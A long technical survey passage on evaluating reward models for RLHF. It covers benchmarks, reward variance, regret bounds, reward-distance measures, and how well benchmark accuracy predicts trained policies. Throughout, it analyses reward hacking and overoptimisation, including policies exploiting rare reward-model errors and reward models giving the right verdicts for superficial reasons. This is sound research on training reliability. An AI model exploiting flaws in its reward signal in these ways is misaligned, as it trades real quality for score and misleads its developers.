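For the factuality portion of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues kept only examples on which GPT-4o and Claude agreed, discarding around 30% of the candidates. The remaining labels are probably more reliable, but the filter doesn't remove mistakes that both models make, and it may remove many of the hardest cases.

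### Disagreement among people

For many prompts, reasonable people prefer different answers. Malik and colleagues avoid most such prompts, arguing that a benchmark based on people's preferences would turn subjective choices into targets for optimisation. They test skills with right and wrong answers, and exclude disputed categories, such as subjective questions, from the safety domain. This makes the labels easier to defend, but it leaves out much of the work that developers still need learned rewards for, such as judging which of two competent stories is better.

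*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the better answer by what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of points that matter to the person who asked it. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" response that covered those points and a "rejected" response that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators rated the chosen responses at about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the rejected ones at about 1.5.

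Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, at 75.9%. It also wrote all the responses, so its lead may partly reflect familiarity with its own writing, even though it wrote both responses in each pair.

The main test also gave the reward models no information about the user, since standard reward models aren't trained to use it. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance scores to a partial overlap between individual preferences and what people generally like. Their human ratings support this, with rejected responses scoring 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. A reward model could therefore often pick the right response without knowing anything about the user, so the scores measure general quality as well as sensitivity to individual preferences.

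### Checking a generative model's reasons

Each of these benchmarks scores only the final ranking, so a generative reward model can get a perfect score even if its reasons are bad. Chen and colleagues checked the reasons on HelpSteer3, a preference data set that includes written human feedback. They used a language model to convert this feedback into reference evaluations, then compared these with each reward model's judgements. They also trained one model to imitate structured evaluations, then applied reinforcement learning in two separate setups, one that rewarded mainly the correct final choice and one that also supervised the reasons.

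| Training | Correct final choice | Correct judgement on a single criterion | Consistency of the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8% | 58.6% | 30.2% |
| Reward for the final choice | 74.9% | 54.3% | 27.4% |
| Supervised reasons as well | 76.7% | 65.8% | 35.3% |

Rewarding only the final choice made the choices more accurate but the reasons worse. A benchmark that tests only rankings would have counted this as an improvement. Chen and colleagues think such a model may pick a winner from superficial cues, such as length, and then write reasons to support the choice. The figures fit that explanation but don't show which cues the model used.

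## Why an accurate reward model can still train a bad policy

Ranking accuracy gives each test pair equal weight, but optimisation makes some responses far more common than they were in the test set. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which affects how quickly a policy learns. A reward model can therefore rank almost every pair correctly and still train a policy to give bad answers, or barely improve it.

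### Rare errors that become common

Suppose one in a thousand of a policy's responses is bad, and the reward model scores those responses above all the others but ranks the rest correctly. A random pair contains exactly one bad response with probability 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.2%, so ranking accuracy is about 99.8%. On a benchmark of 1,000 random pairs, the reward model would make about two errors, which would be easy to mistake for labelling noise.

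Best-of-n returns a bad response whenever the n samples include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 1% for n = 10, 10% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000.

Training with a KL penalty has a similar effect. Suppose the bad responses have a true reward of 0 but a score of 1, while the others have true rewards and scores very close to 0.5. By the formula for the optimal policy, bad responses make up 0.3% of that policy's responses at β = 0.5, 13% at β = 0.1 and 96% at β = 0.05. The reward model's ranking accuracy on the reference policy's responses is 99.8% in all three cases.

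A shortcut can cause such errors if the spurious feature is strongest in responses the policy rarely produces before training, as with the spinning arm in the simulated Reacher task.

### When low error guarantees low regret

Regret measures how much true reward is lost when developers optimise a policy for the reward model's score instead. If J(π) is a policy's average true reward, π* is the policy that maximises J, and π̂ is the policy that maximises the reward model's average score, then the regret is J(π*) − J(π̂). *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) divides this by the gap between the highest and lowest J that any policy can reach, because a loss of 0.1 is minor if that gap is 10 but almost total if it is 0.11.

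The same work notes that good results on a test set only show that a reward function is accurate on the test distribution, and optimisation changes the distribution. Accuracy on the test distribution carries over to the optimised policy under three premises:

1. On the test distribution, the score differs from the true reward by ε on average.
2. Neither π* nor π̂ makes any response more than K times as probable as the test distribution does.
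3. The average score of π̂ is at least as high as that of π*.

By the first two premises, the average error is at most Kε on either policy's responses, so the average score of π* is at least J(π*) − Kε. The average score of π̂ is at least as high as that of π*, and its average true reward is at most Kε below its average score. The regret is therefore at most 2Kε.

In the one-in-a-thousand example, the score is wrong by 1 on 0.1% of responses, so ε is about 0.001. Best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as probable, so K is n. The regret relative to best-of-n with the true reward is at most 0.02 for n = 10. For n = 1,000 the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because rewards only range from 0 to 1.

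If the test distribution gives every possible response some probability, K can't exceed one divided by the smallest probability. A small enough error then guarantees low regret for any policy. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different 100-token responses, so at least one has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ or less. No test could show that the error is small enough for this guarantee.

For any error threshold ε above zero, a reward model can have a test error below ε and still train a policy with the largest possible regret. This can happen if the reward model gives its highest score to the worst responses, and those responses have a total probability below ε in the test. A policy optimised without limit against that reward model will produce only those responses.

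Some analyses use the average ratio between the two distributions instead of the maximum. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), for instance, measures coverage with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over the optimised policy's responses, minus 1. The average is less strict than the maximum when only a few responses have a high ratio. The choice makes little difference in the example, because a policy that gives only the bad responses, in their original proportions, has a ratio of 1,000 for all of them. According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), earlier theory on best-of-n sampling often studied properties such as the trade-off between reward and KL divergence without giving guarantees for cases where the estimated and true rewards differ.

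### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty limits K. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy makes no response more than exp(1/β) times as probable as under the reference policy. Suppose the test responses come from the reference policy, and regret is the loss in KL-penalized true reward. At β = 1, K is at most 2.7, so the regret in the example is at most 0.005. At β = 0.1, K can be as high as 22,026, and the bound is useless again.

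At β = 1, the same limit applies to good responses. An excellent answer that the reference policy gives once in a thousand attempts would still appear less than 0.3% of the time.

*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) bounds how much errors in the learned reward can change the optimal policy. It compares the policy that is optimal for the true reward with the one that is optimal for the learned reward, under the same KL penalty with weight β. The bound applies to the average ratio of a response's probability under the first policy to its probability under the second, over responses sampled from the first. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than δ, ignoring any constant shift, this average is at most exp(2δ/β). With β = 0.1, the bound is 7.4 for δ = 0.1 and 22,026 for δ = 0.5.

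Another option is to optimise cautiously where the data leave the reward uncertain. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a greedy policy, which maximises the fitted reward, with a pessimistic one, which allows for errors in the fit. The greedy policy's guarantee depends on how well the data cover all the policies the learner might choose, whereas the pessimistic policy's guarantee needs good coverage only of the best policy. However, the pessimistic approach requires the learner to know the reference policy and have a useful upper limit on how badly the chosen type of reward model can fit the true reward. A worst-case limit is always available but can be too loose to help.

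### Accurate rankings that teach slowly

A reward model could rank every pair correctly and still score all of a policy's usual responses almost the same. Razin and colleagues show that a policy would then learn very slowly. They measure the spacing of scores by the reward variance for a prompt x:

Var[r(x, y)] = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²],

where y and y′ are independent responses from the policy. Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because a large difference in score counts for little if the policy hardly ever gives one of the two responses.

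A policy with two possible responses shows how reward variance relates to learning. Suppose the policy gives the better response with probability p = σ(θ), where θ is the number that training adjusts, and that this response's reward is higher by Δ. The average reward then rises with θ at the rate p(1 − p)Δ, and the reward variance is p(1 − p)Δ².

| Probability of better response | Score gap | Reward variance | Gradient |
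|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The reward model ranks the two responses correctly in every row. Learning is slow in the second row because the scores are close together, and in the third because the policy rarely gives the better response.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version. Let V be the reward variance for the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

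V^(−1/3).

Dividing V by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by 10. The result applies to both the true reward and the proxy. The proof shows that the higher derivatives shrink with V, as the gradient does, so the policy can't leave the flat region quickly. If only the gradient were small at the start, it could still grow quickly.

The theorem assumes that the policy turns its outputs into probabilities with a softmax, as language models do. It also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. The constant in the bound depends on the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the policy's network, so the theorem doesn't predict how long a particular training run will take.

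Multiplying all the scores by 10 would multiply the variance by 100, but Razin and colleagues doubt this would help much. When the variance is low, sampling noise can dominate the estimated gradient, and rescaling the scores amplifies that noise too. Rescaling did not change the results in their preliminary experiments.

GRPO's rescaling within each group already cancels any uniform shrinking of the reward gaps, apart from the effect of a KL penalty. But this doesn't help when the better response is rare. If the policy gives it 0.1% of the time, only 0.8% of eight-sample groups include it.

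### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

The theorem implies that a very inaccurate reward model can still train a good policy. For example, if a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, a reward model could score the best one far above the others but rank the other 999 in reverse order. It would rank only 999 of the 499,500 pairs correctly, those that include the best response, so its accuracy would be 0.2%. A policy trained on it will still learn to give the best response. Razin and colleagues prove that such a reward model can improve a policy faster than a perfectly accurate one, if the perfectly accurate one scores the policy's usual responses almost the same.

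The full theorem shows that reward models with almost any level of accuracy can train a policy quickly or slowly, so it doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful. Accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking, which matters more as training goes on. In best-of-n sampling, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

The best reward model can also differ between policies, so a single ranking of reward models may not be right for every policy. Suppose responses A and B are equally good, and one reward model gives a high score only to A and another only to B. If a policy often gives A but almost never gives B, it will improve quickly with the first reward model and hardly at all with the second. For a policy that often gives B but almost never gives A, the second is better. Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen even when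 both policies start with the same average true reward.

The proofs for these comparisons use a simpler policy than the general theorem does, with a separate parameter for each response, so learning about one response doesn't change how the policy treats similar ones. A real language model does generalise between responses, which could speed up learning or spread errors.

### Experiments on reward variance

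To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. They relabelled the UltraFeedback data with it and trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs. The mixtures differed in the share of prompts, from none to all, that had on-policy pairs, meaning responses sampled from the initial policy. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's exact rankings but compressed the differences between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale, then used each reward model to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy for six passes through the prompts, with three runs per reward model.

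| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models even worked better than training directly on ArmoRM. But with longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

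After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These figures cover only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary reward models. Among the five trained models, those with more on-policy training pairs had both higher variance and higher accuracy on the policy's own responses, so variance is also confounded with the source of the training pairs.

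In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies on four public reward models, and the best reward model varied between policies. The least accurate, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in proxy reward but not in true reward. High variance helps a policy learn whatever the reward model rewards, including outputs it rewards by mistake.

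These experiments used reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, but policies with at most 3 billion. ArmoRM is also an imperfect stand-in for the true reward because it strongly favours bold text.

Later work uses reward variance to choose training prompts. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, for a basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance, and extends the analysis to GRPO. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that drop prompts the policy nearly always or never solves, or that sample prompts in proportion to their variance. In the *MMR1* theorem, improvement means an increase in the learned reward, so selecting prompts this way doesn't correct a bad reward model.

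### Comparing two reward functions directly

When the true reward is known, as in a simulated task, researchers can compare it with a learned reward without training a policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons to do so. A policy may perform badly because the training algorithm failed, even if the learned reward was right. It may also perform well with a wrong reward. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still chooses A. The mistake appears only when A is unavailable and the agent chooses C over B.

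Subtracting one reward function from the other doesn't work as a comparison. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers but not which policies are best. Potential shaping doesn't change this either. It adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ gives each state a value and γ is the discount on future rewards. An agent then gains points for entering a high-value state and loses them on leaving. Over a long run these terms cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting state.

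Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes both differences. It first replaces each reward function R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where a is the action taken, and the average is over independently drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The averages cancel any shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted functions over a chosen set of moves and returns √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22.

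A small EPIC distance limits the regret, but the limit grows in proportion to a coverage factor K, as in the argument about response probabilities. Gleave and colleagues showed why this matters by designing a reward to do well on the test despite being flawed. An agent had to move around a wall to reach a goal. The "Mirage" reward matched the true reward except near a distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, measured on moves from three sources, and the true return of a policy trained on that reward.

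| Reward | Random actions | Expert actions | Mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

When compared on random or expert moves, Mirage looked closer to the true reward than the reward learned from preferences did, but it trained a far worse policy. Only a mixture of random and expert moves reached the distant spot often enough to reveal how Mirage differed from the true reward.

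### What DARD and STARC repair

Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it uses rewards for impossible moves, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function has not been trained on such moves and may return arbitrary values for them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposes a distance called DARD that draws next states from a model of the environment instead. In a test on a version of the Reacher task, a reward learned from numerical labels trained a policy with a return of 82.3, and one learned from preferences trained a policy with a return of 32.8. On moves from random actions, EPIC rated the worse, preference-learned reward as closer to the true one (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD rated it as farther away (0.064 against 0.050).

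DARD needs a good model of the environment. It is also sensitive to noise when neighbouring moves have nearly the same reward, such as when a robot takes very short steps towards a goal.

Skalse and colleagues found further problems with EPIC. Its limit on regret depends on the size of individual rewards instead of the range of returns that policies can achieve. If the rewards are large but mostly cancel out, a loss that is small relative to them can be as large as that entire range. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. DARD has no proven limit on regret, and impossible moves can still affect it.

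STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that fixes these faults. One version replaces the reward with

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V(s) is the average future reward from state s under some fixed policy, and the average is over the states S′ that can follow action a. Besides shaping, this removes differences in how a reward function divides the same average payment among possible next states. STARC then rescales both converted functions to the same size and measures the distance between them.

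Skalse and colleagues study the worst-case regret from switching to any policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly as the old one. They prove upper and lower bounds on this regret, both proportional to the STARC distance, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the equivalent version of STARC.

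### Why these distances are hard to use for language models

The calculation is simple if a whole response counts as one action, because shaping then reduces to adding a function of the prompt. A developer could subtract each reward function's average for the prompt and correlate what remains. Treating every token as an action is harder, because STARC would then need the average final score from each partial response, and EPIC would need rewards for jumping between unrelated texts.

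A bigger obstacle is that nobody can compute the true reward for most language tasks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing a learned reward with a trusted stand-in. The learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward. But that last distance is unknown for a gold model such as ArmoRM. They also suggest grouping similar reward models, arguing that a larger group is more likely to be right. Shared shortcuts, such as the penalty on hedging, weaken this argument just as they limit ensembles.

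Even with a gold model, coverage remains a problem because STARC's guarantee covers every possible policy, including ones that write nonsense. A reward model that scores nonsense erratically would have a large STARC distance from the true reward, even if a KL penalty kept the policy away from such text. Comparing only realistic responses would give a more relevant number but lose the guarantee, and it could miss a reward like Mirage.

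Sampling adds error too. In a continuous version of Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance was 0, and 1.71 between opposite rewards. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but they were not reliable bounds on regret. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of data that include only a few of the possible moves. This problem is extreme in any practical sample of text.

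## How well benchmark scores predict trained policies

Developers choosing between reward models want the one that will train the best policy. To test whether benchmark scores predict this, researchers optimise policies against several reward models and correlate the quality of the resulting policies with the reward models' scores. The reported correlations range from negative values to 0.96. Much of the disagreement comes from which reward models the researchers compared, how they optimised against them and how they measured policy quality.

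### Reward models with known label noise

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. The reward models differed in the share of training labels that the researchers had flipped at random. Each took a turn as the gold reward model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. Accuracy was the proxy's agreement with the gold model on RewardBench's responses. The researchers also optimised the Llama model against each reward model, using best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and measured the result by

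share of gain = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)).

J is the average gold score, π₀ is the initial policy, π is the policy optimised for the proxy, and π* is the policy optimised for the gold reward with the same settings. If π* raises the gold score from 2 to 6 and π raises it to 5, π achieves 75% of the possible gain and the regret is 25%.

Rankings by accuracy and by share of gain had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. Wen and colleagues also scored the rank of the policy from the most accurate proxy, counting first place as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3 and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. Picking one of the nine proxies at random would average about 0.31, and always getting the second-best policy would give 0.5.

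Measuring a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses did not reliably make it a better predictor. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the compared responses mattered more. The most informative pairs for best-of-n combined a middling response with a poor one, while those for PPO combined a very good response with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy further towards high scores.

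The correlation also varied with the type of prompt. Under best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the gain in maths, while accuracy on the other four categories had correlations between 0.24 and 0.34. Under PPO, the correlation for maths accuracy was 0.15, lower than for any other category. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO training.

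Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With the total number of responses fixed, adding responses per prompt generally worked better than adding prompts. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. With the number of noisy pairwise comparisons fixed instead, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no clear advantage for PPO.

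This design isolates the effect of random label noise, so the correlations may not hold for reward models that differ in their shortcuts and base models. The 90 pairs also reuse the same ten reward models, so they are not independent evidence.

### Policies judged by people

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) uses human votes instead of a gold model. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The second contains 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses from one language model, and a program can check which are correct.

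Besides ranking accuracy, PPE uses human votes to test whether a reward model ranks 20 language models in the same order as people do, and whether it is overconfident. On prompts with checkable answers, it measures how well scores separate correct from incorrect responses, and how often the top-scoring response is correct as the number of samples grows from 1 to 32. A baseline that judged responses by verbosity averaged 46% accuracy on pairs of correct and incorrect responses, so preferring long answers gives no advantage there.

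To test which measures predict a policy's quality, Frick and colleagues selected nine leading general-purpose reward models. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They paired the response each reward model scored highest with one from a randomly drawn rank, using the same rank for every reward model. They then trained one policy on each set of pairs with DPO and collected 12,190 votes on the policies over six days on Chatbot Arena in September 2024.

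The policies scored between 1172 and 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama model. On the usual Elo scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means that people would prefer the best one about 56% of the time. The top policy was trained with Athene-RM-70B, which came from a project that several of the same researchers had worked on. Policies trained with four of the reward models scored slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error. One of those reward models was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which had the highest RewardBench score in the 19-model comparison described earlier.

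RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the policies' Arena scores in this group. PPE's overall correlation with the outcomes reached 0.77, and its best predictor was accuracy on individual human votes. Whether a reward model ranked the 20 language models in the same order as people did predicted almost nothing. Mathematics was the most predictive of the five tests with checkable answers. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories also predicted outcomes better than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

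These correlations are imprecise because they come from only nine reward models. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from 0.2 to 0.95, and that doesn't account for the many measures and categories the researchers compared. The experiment also used DPO on a fixed set of responses, which gives a policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors than PPO does.

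### RewardBench 2 under best-of-n and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict reward models' results when selecting responses. They generated 16 responses per prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a Llama-based model fine-tuned on example answers, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. They used a fairly weak model because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the choice of response made little difference. The prompts came from seven tests covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and average results on these tests was 0.87, and factuality was the most predictive domain.

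They then trained the same Tulu model with PPO on 17 reward models and averaged the policies' results over nine tests. Before PPO, the model scored 54.1. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tests, so its figures aren't comparable with the PPO results.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
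| Matched, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The matched reward models started from a Tulu model and trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Their benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, but the results of the policies trained with them differed by only 1.2. Other reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but was trained differently afterwards. These had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with them hardly improved the policy. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not bring their policies up to the level of those trained with matched reward models. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with RewardBench, RM-Bench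 and PPE.

These results are limited evidence for a general rule because they cover only three reward models from one other lineage and two trained on other prompts. They also don't explain why a mismatch hurts PPO but not best-of-n. A mismatch succeeded in the DPO experiment above, where people preferred a Llama policy trained with a reward model from the InternLM2 family over the original policy.

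Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply a successful reward model's training method to a model from their own policy's lineage, using that policy's prompts, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasons, which allows another check. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first compares two with almost the same accuracy. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's human votes. The researchers trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each, using the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on math, science, coding, instruction-following and chat tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

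To examine the reward models' reasons, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct preference, or combine explanations from human labellers. Gemini then identified the deciding factors in the reference and checked whether the reward model's explanation included them. In one example, the better answer to someone upset about a failed presentation was the more compassionate one. A reward model chose that answer, but for its bulleted list rather than its compassion.

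RRM-32B gave such mismatched reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues combine both requirements in a fidelity score, the share of all comparisons in which the verdict is correct and the reasons match:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons).

This gives 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

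Across what appear to be seven reward models, accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policies' average results, depending on the benchmark, while fidelity correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this gap depends on RRM-32B. In the published results for the other six models, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity, so accuracy is no longer a poor predictor, though fidelity is still better.

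Lai and colleagues also trained reward models to give better reasons for their verdicts. The standard method rewarded any correct verdict, while theirs rewarded a correct verdict only if an open-weight language model also approved the reasons. The table shows the policy's average score on eight tests, which was 53.9 before training.

| Reward model | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
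|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 without further training | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone raised the larger model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5% but lowered its fidelity from 44.5% to 40.1%. The policy trained with it still did slightly better than before, so lower fidelity doesn't always mean a worse policy. The measure also depends heavily on Gemini, which wrote the reference explanations and judged the models' explanations against them. Gemini 3 Pro itself had the highest fidelity of the models tested on HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2, though not on PPE. A preference can have several good reasons, and a written explanation may not show what determined the verdict.

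### Measuring overoptimisation directly

Accuracy would be enough to predict overoptimisation if a reward model's errors were simple random noise. Suppose, as Wen and colleagues do, that the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Let d be the fraction of any gain in score that reflects a gain in true reward. The expected accuracy is then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π.

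In the earlier best-of-16 example, where quality and length contributed equally to the score, d was 0.5, which corresponds to an accuracy of 75% under the formula. At 90% accuracy, d would be about 0.90.

Wen and colleagues' reward models did not always follow this relationship. When the gold standard was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger. When the gold standard was a model trained on 15% flipped labels, the score eventually declined for nearly all proxies, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first case. The researchers suspect that errors other than independent noise cause the decline.

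A developer can look for this decline without training a policy. PPE plots how often the reward model selects a correct answer as n increases, and records the highest value and the value at n = 32. If the curve rises from 40% to 60% at n = 8 and falls to 52% at n = 32, accuracy has dropped 8 percentage points from its peak. Averages over all five tests can hide such losses. On PPE's coding test, many reward models selected worse answers as n increased.

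These curves predicted the human votes on DPO policies less well than simple accuracy did. Frick and colleagues think the curves may be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation, but they didn't test this. Even a flat curve up to n = 32 is weak evidence about PPO, which can produce responses the original policy would almost never give.

### Why the studies disagree

The table includes another such test, in which Ma and colleagues used six scalar reward models to optimise a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. The correlations are not strictly comparable, because some studies compare rankings and others compare the values themselves.

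| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Measure of success | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Gold reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Gold reward model | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 for PPE, negative for RewardBench |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven tests | 0.87 |
| Lai and colleagues | About 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
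| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Judge with users' criteria | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Judge with users' criteria | 0.37 |

How well a benchmark predicts policy results may depend mostly on the range of reward models compared. In Malik and colleagues' published PPO results, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and policy results is 0.72 across all 17 reward models. Without the three trained on flipped labels, it is −0.72. Among the nine good matched models, it is −0.26, though their policies are so similar that this may be noise. A benchmark can therefore identify very poor reward models and still not help in choosing among good ones. Frick and colleagues tested only leading reward models, which may partly explain the negative correlation they found for RewardBench.

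The optimiser also matters, because reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores, while best-of-n depends only on their order. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter judge had high accuracy on fixed responses but gave nearly identical scores within each of the eight groups of responses examined. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied scores and led to the best policy in the comparison. Eight groups are a small sample, and the judges also differed in other ways.

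*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a later study of policy-gradient training (the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO), also reports poor results for RewardBench 2. In its experiments, accuracy on the benchmark correlated negatively with the policy's improvement and was much less predictive than other versions of ranking accuracy. The trends were similar when the researchers changed the prompts, replaced the gold reward model, or had a GPT model judge the policies instead.

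Results for best-of-n also vary. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites correlations between benchmark scores and best-of-n performance that range from −0.4 to 0.4 for RewardBench and from 0 to 0.7 for another benchmark, RMB. These are below the 0.87 for RewardBench 2, so the choice of optimiser alone can't explain the disagreement.

The way success is measured can also affect which benchmark appears to predict it better. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, had a correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The difference of 0.07 is too small to show that one benchmark predicts better. The study also measured success with BERTScore, which compares a response's text with a counsellor's reference response, so a helpful answer that took a different approach could get a low score. In the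 PPE experiment, adjusting the human votes for style slightly weakened the correlations with the human-preference measures but didn't change those with the correctness measures.

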